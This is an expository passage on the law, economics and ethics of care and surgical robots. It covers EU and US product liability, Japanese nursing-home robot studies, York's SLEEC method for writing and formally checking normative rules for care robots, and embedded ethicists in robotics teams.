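The recorder would help an injured patient, but it would also record her at home every day. Kim and colleagues designed Dori to track falls without storing pictures. A liability lawyer might want the robot to keep recordings, and a privacy lawyer might object.

RoboLaw was a real collaboration and influenced some of the advice that lawmakers received, but it produced advice on regulation, which the team did not use to change how a particular robot behaves. The contributions of the surgeons and engineers are also easier to trace than those of the philosophers. The ethical study of cars concluded that people care about comfort, freedom, privacy and equality as well as safety, and the study of care robots raised concerns about dignity and isolation. But the proposals to Parliament on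 surgical and care robots are mainly about compensation, training and the market.

### Should manufacturers pay less or more?

Bertolini and Palmerini thought that existing liability rules did little to improve safety and could discourage companies from making useful robots. A prosthetic hand that suddenly opens might drop a cup or cause a car crash, so its manufacturer cannot easily estimate what it may have to pay. They proposed a no-fault fund, financed partly by manufacturers, that would compensate people without a lawsuit. For safety, they would rely on detailed technical standards.

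Their main evidence came from American aviation. They wrote that after Congress limited aircraft manufacturers' liability, accidents did not increase and a failing industry recovered. The comparison with robots is weaker than it sounds. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 mostly protects makers of small planes from lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Those makers remained liable for new planes, and engineers had long experience of how small planes fail. If the law exempted a care robot's manufacturer from the day of sale, the manufacturer would not be liable even for new robots, and engineers lack comparable experience of how care robots fail.

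*Liability for robots II* (2021), by the economist Alice Guerra and the legal scholars Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, came close to the opposite conclusion. It proposed "manufacturer residual liability", under which operators (whoever uses the robot, such as a hospital) and victims (third parties, such as patients) pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest.

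| | Operator careful | Operator negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Victim careful | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| Victim negligent | Victim bears the loss | Depends on the version of the negligence rule |

An operator could be negligent by using a medical robot on the wrong patient, ignoring its alerts or skipping maintenance. If nobody was negligent, the manufacturer would pay even if the robot had no defect. Guerra and colleagues focus mainly on harm from a robot's decisions, as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour. They think a robot cannot be negligent, because it only executes an algorithm. How often it errs depends on how much research went into that algorithm, so they want the company that funds the research to be liable for the errors.

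Their model adds up the costs to everyone involved:

(*wz* / *r*) × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*

The first term is the expected loss from accidents. It grows with how much the operator uses the robot (*w*), how much the victim does things that expose him to it (*z*), and the size of the loss (*L*). It shrinks as the operator takes more care (*x*), the victim takes more care (*y*), or the manufacturer spends more on research (*r*). The function *p* describes how people's care affects the chance of an accident. The remaining terms are the costs of care and research. The cost of research isn't multiplied by use, because a company that has developed a safer algorithm doesn't have to develop it again each time the robot lifts someone.

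Research spending is at its best level when another euro prevents exactly one euro of expected loss, which gives *r*² = *wzpL*. If *wzpL* is 10,000, with money in thousands of euros, a manufacturer that spends 50 on research faces an expected loss of 200, for a total of 250. Spending 200 reduces the expected loss to 50, but the total is again 250. The total is lowest, at 200, when research spending and expected loss are both 100. In the model, a manufacturer that pays for both research and accidents will therefore spend 100 on research, while one that pays only for research has no reason to choose safety.

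By the same reasoning, Guerra and colleagues expect safer robots to be cheaper. In the sensor example under strict liability, a robot with the sensor costs its manufacturer 100 euros a year less than one without, so the company can charge less for it. Hospitals would then buy the safer robot because of its price, even if they could not judge its safety.

A hospital that is always careful would pay nothing for accidents, so it might use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues reply that the robot can count its uses, and the manufacturer can charge a fee per use to cover the added risk. This works for taxis, but it could be harmful on a hospital ward, because a fee each time the robot turns a patient in bed would give managers a reason to turn patients less often.

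The rule would also give manufacturers a strong reason to collect evidence that somebody else was negligent. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps operators careful. Nurses may disagree if the machine that helps them lift patients also collects evidence that its manufacturer can use against them. A nurse who skipped a check because she was alone on the shift might look negligent in the recording, even though her employer decided to have her work alone.

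The proposal has other limits. It depends on price competition, but Bertolini and Palmerini reported that only a few companies in the world made surgical robots. It does not cover robots that people have no control over. If the operator is also the victim, ordinary product liability applies, so an old man who uses a care robot alone at home would gain little from the new rule. The argument is also mathematical, and Guerra and colleagues did not test it on accident records.

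Neither law nor economics gives design teams a single answer about who should pay when a robot causes harm. Bertolini and Palmerini disagree with Guerra and colleagues partly because they worry about different failures. Bertolini and Palmerini feared that a company would never build the prosthetic hand, while Guerra and colleagues feared that it would build an unsafe robot. The first fear is more reasonable when the market is small and losses are unpredictable, and the second when many hospitals already want to buy the robot. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) lists the balance between encouraging innovation and protecting fundamental rights as one of four dilemmas in regulating robots.

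### The law in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the European Union's new rules on product liability. They apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Robots already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, so for some years two identical robots on one ward could fall under different rules.

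The new directive covers software as well as physical goods. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those the directive lists are directly relevant to a care robot:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use it
- whether it can go on learning after the sale
- the specific needs of the people it is meant for
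- whether it has failed to prevent harm, if preventing harm is its purpose

Other fields can help settle each of these questions. Nurses know how hurried staff will really use a lifting arm. Psychologists can measure what relatives expect of a robot that detects falls, though people may be entitled to expect more or less than they do.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, she can ask a court to make the company disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules address much of the concern about proof raised in RoboLaw without requiring a black box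 in every robot, although a company that can show what its robot did will find it easier to defend itself.

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But if it controls the robot's software after the sale, it remains responsible for defects in updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. So the manufacturer's duties can continue for years after the design team has moved on to other work.

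The directive is tougher on manufacturers than Guerra and colleagues would be when a defect and a nurse's mistake together injure a patient, because the nurse's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. It is more lenient in that it requires a defect, though it does not require carelessness. If the arm with the 400-euro sensor still injures a patient, and a court finds that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the patient has no claim under the directive and bears the remaining loss, much as she would under negligence.

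American law comes closer to the economists' test. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary that state courts may follow or reject, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. A patient could argue that the sensor was such an alternative, and her argument would be strong if it cost 400 euros but much weaker if it cost 4,000.

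In the EU, a legal claim that someone, such as a hospital, was at fault still depends mostly on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Safety law applies before anyone is hurt. The Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs most robots that are not medical devices, and it defines machines so broadly that it covers almost any assembly with a moving part. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace it on 20 January 2027. The new regulation addresses machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and it requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working closely with a machine. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI built into products under EU safety law from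 August 2027 to August 2028.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Lawsuits concern individual accidents, but a robot can also affect a nursing home in ways nobody would sue over. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied these effects in Japan, where the population is ageing quickly and nursing homes struggle to find staff. The robots included machines that help lift or move residents and sensors that monitor them in bed.

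In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), the three economists used differences in how generously Japanese prefectures subsidised robots. If homes in the generous prefectures bought more robots and also employed more people, the robots may be the reason. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a well-run home may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep its staff. The method works only if the subsidies affected staffing through robots alone. It could mislead if, for example, prefectures that subsidised robots also helped nursing homes recruit in other ways.

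The economists found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses. The increase was in "non-regular" staff on flexible contracts. The homes also had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload.

A later study by the same three, *Robots and labor in nursing homes* (2025), followed homes over time and looked at care as well as jobs. Homes that adopted robots again had more staff and retained them better, and care workers shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. The homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. This evidence is less conclusive about whether robots caused the changes, because a manager who introduces them may improve other things in the same year.

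Many patients and relatives in the PfleKoRo interviews feared that robots would replace nurses, and these studies are the best evidence against that fear. But the Japanese homes had too few workers to begin with, and Japan sets minimum staffing levels for them. A hospital with enough nurses and a tight budget might behave differently. An increase in jobs also doesn't mean the jobs are better, and a nurse whose monthly pay falls may not think a lighter workload makes up for it.

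A design team can still learn from the studies what to measure. Most robot tests in the earlier cases checked the machine's performance, such as whether it named a danger or predicted the right instrument. The economists measured what happened to staff and residents after the machine arrived. Pressure sores are a particularly useful measure because a catalogue of dangerous objects is likely to miss them. A robot that never injures anyone could still make care worse if managers used it as a reason to visit residents less often.

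### A harm that the calculation permits

Now suppose the sensor costs 600 euros a year instead of 400, and that 1,000 of the arms are in use. The sensors would cost 600,000 euros a year and prevent 10 of the 20 injuries, which would save 500,000 euros, so they would fail a cost-benefit test. Strict liability would not change the decision, because compensating 20 injured patients would cost the manufacturer 1 million euros, while fitting the sensors and compensating 10 patients would cost 1.1 million. The manufacturer would leave the sensors out, and ten people a year would suffer injuries that it knew how to prevent.

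Under Hutler and colleagues' version of nonmaleficence, the company cannot justify one patient's broken hip by what everyone else saves, even if it compensates her afterwards. People do not usually think that someone may break another person's hip as long as he can afford the damages.

An economist could answer that the money has other uses. If 100,000 euros spent on extra nurses would prevent more than ten injuries, buying the sensors would leave more people hurt. The economist could add that if 50,000 euros seems too little for a broken hip, the figure should be higher, and that the sensor would pass the test at any figure above 60,000 euros. No affordable arm is perfectly safe. Ten people a year are injured even with the sensor, so a principle that forbade any risk of harm would forbid the arm, and nurses would again injure their backs.

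The last point is the strongest, and it shows that nonmaleficence needs some account of acceptable risk. The first depends on what happens to the money saved. A manufacturer that leaves out the sensors keeps the saving or lowers its price, and it does not normally hire nurses for the hospital, so the people who gain from the cheaper arm are different from the patients who get hurt.

The figure for the injury can also be biased against nursing home residents, because courts usually base part of the damages on lost earnings, and most residents have none. If this reduced the cost of the injury from 50,000 euros to 30,000, even the original 400-euro sensor would fail the test, since it would save only 300 euros. The calculation would then give the least protection to the people whose bones break most easily. The EU directive partly guards against this by requiring courts to consider the specific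 needs of the product's intended users.

The two approaches are easier to combine if they govern different decisions. Nonmaleficence suits decisions about how the robot responds to a danger it has detected. If the arm senses resistance and the patient cries out, it should stop, even though stopping takes up a nurse's time. Cost-benefit analysis is better suited to deciding how much to spend on making unknown or unlikely dangers rarer. The sensor is a difficult case because it determines which dangers the arm can detect. A company that left out the sensor to save money could not defend the arm by saying it had detected no danger.

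### Legal but wrong

A robot can also comply with the law and still wrong someone. The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover humiliation that causes no medically recognised harm. The Johns Hopkins group wanted its catalogue to include emotional and dignitary harms, most of which would give a patient no claim under the directive. When Dori watches Mr A undress after he has asked it not to, he almost certainly has no claim under product liability law, though privacy law may help him.

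Lawyers have a good reply to the complaint that the law requires too little. Elected legislatures make the law, courts enforce it, and companies can find out in advance what it requires. An ethicist on a design team has no such authority, and another ethicist might give different advice. RoboLaw's lawyers also treated law and ethics as connected. They started from the fundamental rights the EU recognises, including dignity and privacy, and asked for an ethical analysis before the legal one.

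Ethicists can reply that legal rights are of little use to people who cannot enforce them. If a robot speaks to a man with dementia as if he were a child, he is unlikely to find a lawyer and may not remember the incident. A manufacturer that acts only on the threat of lawsuits therefore has no reason to prevent such treatment. Preventing it would take either a safety inspector who checks for it or a designer who rules it out from the start. That designer would have to know how staff speak to residents on a good ward, which a care worker could explain better than a lawyer or an economist.

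## Lawyers, philosophers, clinicians and engineers writing rules together at York

Even if a care worker explains exactly how staff speak to residents on a good ward, an engineer still has to turn her explanation into something a program can follow. Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for this. It turns broad norms, such as respect for dignity, into precise rules for a machine's behaviour. These are called SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

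*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a robot that helps a physically impaired person get dressed at home. Its eight authors include lawyers, a philosopher and computer scientists. The robot has cameras and speech recognition, and it can call a support team and open or close the curtains. Townsend and colleagues expect the empathy to come from the robot's designers, so the word "empathetic" does not mean that the robot would feel anything.

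### From privacy to a rule about curtains

The method has five stages. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers, ethicists, developers and members of the public to take part, but they assign only a few tasks to specific professions. For the other tasks, readers can infer from the question under discussion who could answer it.

The first stage is to list the principles that matter for the robot in its setting. Philosophers can draw on Ross's prima facie duties and the four principles of biomedical ethics, and lawyers on human rights and data protection law. For the dressing robot, the list includes beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and privacy. Townsend and colleagues do not rank these principles, because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. Engineers cannot program any of them yet, but they know which concerns to consider.

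In the second stage, roboticists explain what the robot can do, and the participants replace each principle with a proxy, something specific that the robot can act on. Consent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. They then link the proxies to the robot's capabilities. Healthcare professionals link the robot's voice to the user's psychological health, since it can be used to reassure her. Engineers learn which technical choices have ethical consequences. A camera-based motion sensor, for instance, raises more privacy concerns than an infrared one. Each link can lead to a first rule. Speech recognition lets the user give instructions, which supports her autonomy, so one first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when she tells it to.

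The participants next look for ways the first rule could wrong somebody. A carer, for example, would soon notice that the user may be undressed when making the request. Lawyers check the rule against legislation and standards.

The fourth stage deals with conflicts between principles, in this case autonomy and privacy. The engineer needs to know which principle takes priority and exactly when. Townsend and colleagues give priority to privacy and write this as a defeater, a stated circumstance in which a rule does not apply or a different response replaces the usual one. The robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why.

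In the last stage, the participants check the longer rule for new problems. A refusal might upset the user badly, so Townsend and colleagues add a second defeater, which has the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed. Someone with clinical experience would have to say what counts as high distress. The exception also creates work for the lawyers, because the robot has to recognise her emotions, and the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, would require it to tell her that it is doing this. The participants repeat the last three stages until further work no longer makes them more confident in the rule.

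The finished rule is questionable because the privacy at stake is the user's own, and a competent adult can presumably give it up. Under this rule, the robot refuses a woman who calmly asks for sunlight while she changes, but obeys her if she becomes very upset.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues reorder the stages to put the robot's capabilities first. They treat the list of capabilities as open to change, so a principle can lead engineers to add or remove one. Their example is a home robot from the ALMI project. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its tasks, which include helping to cook pasta and calling for help after a fall. Published ethical guidelines then suggested a further capability, checking whether the person agrees to the call.

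In this version, the team cancels the project if the participants cannot agree on the rules, or if the rules require something engineers cannot build or afford. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome. This could give a nurse or patient much more influence than a survey about a finished robot would, if the company paying for the work accepts the result.

### The formal rule and the checker

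The 2022 rule has no deadlines and does not define "highly distressed". In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025), Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues give a version that a computer can check. They developed the language for such rules with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These experts strongly preferred "unless" clauses to the if-then-else that programmers usually use, mainly because "unless" made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

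| Part of the rule | In plain words | In the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | When the user asks, open the curtains within a minute | `when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` |
| First defeater | If she is underdressed, refuse within half a minute | `unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds` |
| Second defeater | If her distress is above medium, open them within a minute | `unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` |

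If both defeaters apply, the last one takes precedence. The request is an event, which happens at a particular moment, while dress and distress are measures, which the robot can check at any time. The engineer has to make all three available to the program, which requires a camera and software to determine whether she is underdressed.

A tool called SLEECVAL checks whether rules written in this language clash. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, illustrate it with two rules from an early set for the dressing robot:

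- Rule A: when the user asks, open the curtains within three seconds.
- Rule B: when the user asks and is undressed, do not open the curtains.

SLEECVAL translates each rule into a description of the sequences of events it allows. It then combines the two descriptions and searches for a point where nothing can happen next. If the user asks for the curtains to be opened while she is undressed, the rules reach such a point after three seconds. Rule A requires the curtains to open before any more time passes, but Rule B forbids opening them. The tool reports this sequence, which shows the experts the situation they overlooked. They can remove the conflict by making Rule B an exception to Rule A, as in the table.

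SLEECVAL also detects redundant rules. If one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the first adds nothing. The tool identifies the redundancy because the two rules together allow the same sequences as the second alone.

Because the tool compares rules in pairs, its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. The nine rules in the early set took less than 30 seconds. At that rate, 100 rules could take up to an hour and 200 rules up to four hours. Getir Yaman and colleagues expected tens of minutes at most. That would be right if the rules in a large set have less in common, because the tool skips pairs that share no event or measure. Either way, a team could run the check overnight.

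The 2025 framework adds a check of the robot's design against the rules, which is useful because engineers can misread a rule that everyone has agreed on. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe one design for the dressing robot in which it opens the curtains only if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed. It would refuse a distressed user whom the rule requires it to obey. In their other example, a design for a firefighting drone broke one of the two rules they checked it against.

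### Five experts and a cold room

To evaluate the language, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts. Their fields were psychology and ethics; law and ethics; ethics; moral psychology and law; and engineering. The experts first wrote rules separately, then met to discuss them. The table combines the results with those of the 2023 study.

| Study | Robot | Rules | Conflicting pairs | Redundant pairs |
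|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dressing robot | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | Firefighting drone | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2025 | Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| 2025 | Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 |

The experts wrote 14 of the 21 rules for the dressing robot, and the researchers added seven to test other features of the language. Only six of the experts' rules matched what the robot could do. The other eight relied on capabilities the experts had imagined, as the researchers had encouraged them to do. In a session of about two hours, the experts agreed that every problem the tool had found was genuine, and ended up with 16 rules.

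The three conflicts the tool found for the dressing robot arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for a capability, not because lawyers and ethicists disagreed. The experts resolved each conflict by deleting one of the two rules. Finding such duplicates is useful for any group that writes rules separately, but it is weak evidence that the tool helps people settle differences about values.

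The experts also had to change some rules to fit the language. They had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with exact times, and any ban on an action had to say when it ends, because an open-ended ban would disable the capability permanently. Exact times are useful when somebody knows the right number. One rule gives the robot two minutes to dress an underdressed user, but only 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees and 60 seconds if it is below 17. The rule is labelled "ethical" and "empathetic", and its purpose is the user's well-being.

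A carer would probably warm the room before dressing the user. The robot can control the heating, and Townsend and colleagues had mentioned a comfortable temperature as something a human carer naturally thinks of. Pulling a sleeve over a stiff arm twice as fast could hurt the user. None of the five experts came from nursing or care work, so the rule may simply reflect which fields were represented.

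### Rules that pass the check and are still wrong

Rules can be consistent with one another and still not express what their writers meant. One published rule for the dressing robot requires it to call support within a minute if the user falls, unless she does not agree to the call, unless there is an emergency. The experts presumably meant that an emergency overrides her refusal. But in this language, a final exception with no response of its own cancels the whole rule, as Getir Yaman and colleagues explain with a drone example. Read that way, the rule does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency, even if the user wants help. Checking the rules for conflicts would not reveal this, because the cancelled rule requires nothing that could conflict with another rule.

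Two of the rules that Townsend and colleagues suggested in 2022 show a different problem. Under one rule, the robot closes the curtains when it dresses the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody can see in. The rule about opening the curtains has no such exception. On the tenth floor, the robot could therefore dress the user with the curtains open, but would refuse to open them if she asked while undressed. The checker reports no conflict because the robot can obey both rules, although only one of them allows for the lower risk of being seen on a high floor.

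A program can find some errors of this sort by checking the whole set of rules against a list of what the robot must be able to do and what it must never allow. According to Calinescu and colleagues, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) introduced this method. In their example, the ALMI robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would leave him there. The program detects this because someone has specified that the robot must be able to get help for a person who does not respond. The solution is to apply the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking whether he is okay and waiting for an answer. A nurse would ask first, and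 might well have objected to the original rule.

Calinescu and colleagues also describe a conflict between this rule and another that requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a man falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot is still banned from calling when the two minutes run out. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

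This removes that clash, but it also changes how long the man's refusal counts, even when there is no smoke. The team could instead have kept the four minutes and added an exception for fire. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept both solutions. The man, his carers and perhaps an ethicist should choose between them, because the choice determines how long the robot respects his "no" when he is frightened.

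The shorter ban also leaves a conflict when the events happen in the opposite order. If the man falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, a robot that has not yet called has 30 seconds left to do so but must not call for a minute. It can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds. Elsewhere, Calinescu and colleagues describe giving the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running, which would also work and is easier to justify.

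Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, try to move such choices to an early stage of design. They set out human values as goals alongside the system's practical goals, then derive SLEEC rules from both, so that people can negotiate conflicts at that stage. Their case study is a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

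### Language models and questions to the user

Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried SLEECVAL for the 2023 study. They found it easy to use but wanted clearer explanations of conflicts than the raw sequences of events it reported. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool for checking whole rulesets. Its developers removed irrelevant details from the conflict reports and added missing ones. Four people from different disciplines took part in the tool's evaluation.

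*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to help people write and analyse rules and keep them consistent, according to a later summary by an Italian and German team. In 2025 Alex Kleijwegt, Sinem Getir Yaman and Radu Calinescu presented a tool in which a language model helps experts understand and repair faulty rules. Calinescu and colleagues include it in their process alongside the formal checker.

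This division of work is sensible because the checker can confirm that a repair the model suggests removes the conflict, though not that the repair is a good one. The one-minute ban would have passed the checker if the model had suggested it, and a tired group of experts might have approved it too. It would be safer for the model to offer several repairs and explain what each would mean for the person on the floor.

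Townsend and four colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, in which the robot and the user settle some conflicts between norms by interacting. In the curtain example, the robot could tell the user that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants the curtains open. This would respect her privacy and her autonomy, and she would not have to become upset to get her way.

The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* records a similar solution. It marks the corrections that participants made after checking the robot's rules. One correction resolves a conflict by adding an event called AskCallHelp, whose name suggests that the robot asks about calling for help instead of deciding for itself.

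Asking works only if the person can answer and the decision is hers to make. It would not help an unconscious man, and a person with advanced dementia may not understand the question. Repeated questions can also become a way of wearing someone down. Dori, the Korean home robot, asks again when a person tells it to stop filming, and keeps filming in the meantime.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

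The York checks take place before anyone uses the robot. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, who work at two Italian institutions and one German one, built a system that applies SLEEC rules while the robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the system, using the example of a humanoid robot that guides people with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

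One part of the system turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising". Another applies the rules to these conditions, and a third turns the result into instructions for the robot. The rules are separate from the robot's ordinary software, so a rehabilitation centre could change them without rebuilding the robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested their nine rules on 750 random combinations of conditions, and the system chose the required action every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The delay grew with the number of rules and exceptions, but the team considers it negligible for rulesets of realistic size. The researchers simulated the conditions and derived the correct answers from the rules themselves, so the results show that the system applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that a real robot would recognise the conditions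 or that the rules are good. The team also demonstrated the system on a humanoid robot called ARI, but that version does not yet handle time limits.

The researchers wrote the rules themselves and asked four experts to review them. All four worked in computer science or related areas, and each had published research on SLEEC. The team chose them by convenience sampling, meaning it asked people who were easy to reach.

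The reviewers disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The third thought it only reflected a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted that view. Their choice changed the rule's label but not the robot's behaviour. The question was partly legal, but no lawyer was present.

The lack of clinicians may matter more. When a patient does fewer repetitions than expected, the robot first encourages him, and only then considers whether he has a physical problem and should see a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions. But exercise can lower blood sugar dangerously in some people with diabetes, and weakness is one of the signs. The patient's watch sends glucose trends to the robot, but the rule does not mention them. A nurse would probably want the robot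 to check them before encouraging him. The researchers reply that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program, not in its SLEEC rules. This is reasonable if the main program does cover them.

### Would engineers alone do worse?

Of the cases so far, the York method sets out in the most detail what each profession should do. But nobody involved has shown that a mixed group writes better rules than engineers alone would. The 2025 evaluation tested whether experts could express their concerns in the language, whether the tools found the right problems, how fast the tools ran, and how easy they were to use. A comparison would not be hard to set up. A team of engineers and a mixed team could each write rules for the same robot, and carers and users could judge how it would behave under each set in 50 everyday situations, without knowing which team had written which rules.

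Calinescu and colleagues report that people without technical training often propose rules that are impossible to build, and that engineers overlook the subtleties of norms. They want universities to teach each group something of the other's field. Their report supports using mixed teams, but it draws on experience of such teams rather than a test of them.

A simple way to catch mistakes like the faulty rule about falls in an emergency would be to read a few dozen cases back to the participants and compare their answers with the program's. A lawyer or a carer is unlikely to spot such a mistake in the formal text, and an engineer may not know what the group intended. But if the engineer asks the carer what the robot should do when a woman has fallen, it is an emergency and she wants help, the carer's answer will differ from the program's. Checking cases this way would test the rules against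 what people meant, which comparing the rules with each other cannot do. The method resembles the Andersons' use of ethicists' verdicts on cases, except that it would check rules people had already written.

### Cases nobody thought of

A SLEEC rule applies unless one of its listed exceptions does, so in a situation nobody foresaw, the robot still follows the rule, without any sign that something is wrong. Suppose the undressed user hears a crash in the street and wants to see whether her husband is hurt. She is worried but not highly distressed, so the robot refuses to open the curtains.

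Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will ever be complete, and quote Alan Turing in support. But they argue that a complete rule would be too long for anyone to use, and that their method lets people add exceptions as they learn more. This answers the complaint that the rules are rigid, but only if someone notices the failure and reports it, and a user who lives alone may just stop asking. Calinescu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to adapt to norms that become apparent only after the robot is in use, because a robot that changes its own rules could lose the guarantees that earlier checks provided.

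The Johns Hopkins group's harm ontology has a similar weakness. Instructing the robot to call a person in unusual situations would help in both cases, but only if it could recognise those situations.

### Who gets invited

Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to settle every moral conflict, and they think it may even reveal deeper ones. In their view, consultation still gives the rules legitimacy, because people who dislike a rule can see that the robot's makers heard the objections and how they reached a decision.

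That argument depends on who takes part, and the 2022 paper lists the kinds of people to invite but does not say who should choose them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) summarises the method as one in which philosophers, ethicists, lawyers, domain experts and other professionals extract the rules. That summary does not name users or members of the public, whom Townsend and colleagues had included. None of the five experts of 2025 or the four reviewers of 2026 appears to have taken part as a user of such a robot.

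Whoever decides whom to invite can therefore influence the rules without writing any of them. A manufacturer that wanted fewer interruptions could invite experts in efficient care and leave out a patients' group, and the resulting rules would still pass the checker. The method would be fairer if, for example, an organisation of care home residents could choose its own representative, and if the published rules listed who had asked for each exception and who had objected.

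## Ways of organising the collaboration: ethicists in laboratories, committees and standards

The York method guides a group in writing rules once its members have agreed to take part. It does not settle who employs them, how long they stay, or what happens when they disagree with the engineers. Researchers and institutions have handled these matters mainly by calling meetings of experts, placing ethicists inside technical teams, proposing review committees, and publishing standards.

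### An expert meeting in Genoa

In 2006 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio brought roboticists and humanities scholars together in Genoa to discuss the ethics of robotics. The meeting was part of EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, and led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a survey of the ethical problems that different kinds of robots were likely to cause. The roadmap covered the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, but not the rules that robots themselves should follow.

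A meeting like this costs little and suits an early stage, when nobody is sure what the problems are, but the experts leave before the engineers make most of their choices. An engineer may not think of a roadmap's privacy warning two years later, when deciding how long a robot should keep its camera images.

Responsible research and innovation is a broader approach. Researchers try to anticipate the effects of a technology, reflect on their own aims, include the people affected, and change course in response. The PfleKoRo team followed this approach when developing their robot arm for nurses. However, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, point out that its advocates have mostly focused on policy and governance.

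### Ethicists in a Munich robotics team

McLennan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) recommend embedded ethics, in which ethicists work inside a technical team throughout development, preferably as full members. If a team cannot afford this, an ethicist from elsewhere could join its regular meetings. McLennan and colleagues think it is not enough for developers to call an ethicist when they notice a problem, because they may miss some problems.

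According to *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024), TUM researchers have run seven such projects in health technology since 2019. One was METHAD, the program that learned from ethics casebooks. Another, Responsible Robotics, dealt with care robots and ran from 2020 to 2024 alongside TUM's Geriatronics Initiative. In that initiative, 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers worked under six senior ones. The initiative's main robot, GARMI, is a humanoid meant to help older people with rehabilitation, remote medical examinations and emergencies.

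In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe how they organised their project. Four academic groups each supplied one or two junior researchers for the daily work. The groups specialised in medical ethics, law, robotics, and science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other. Two roboticists from the Geriatronics Initiative were full members, paid from the ethics project's grant, and introduced the other members to their colleagues at the initiative. The project's members met weekly, and the entire team met every three months. The embedded researchers attended the initiative's planning meetings and visited its laboratory once pandemic restrictions allowed.

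The money came from the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which divided it equally among the four groups, so the ethicists did not depend on the roboticists or the lawyers for their salaries. The paper's funding statement also lists LongLeif GaPa, a non-profit company, without specifying what it paid for.

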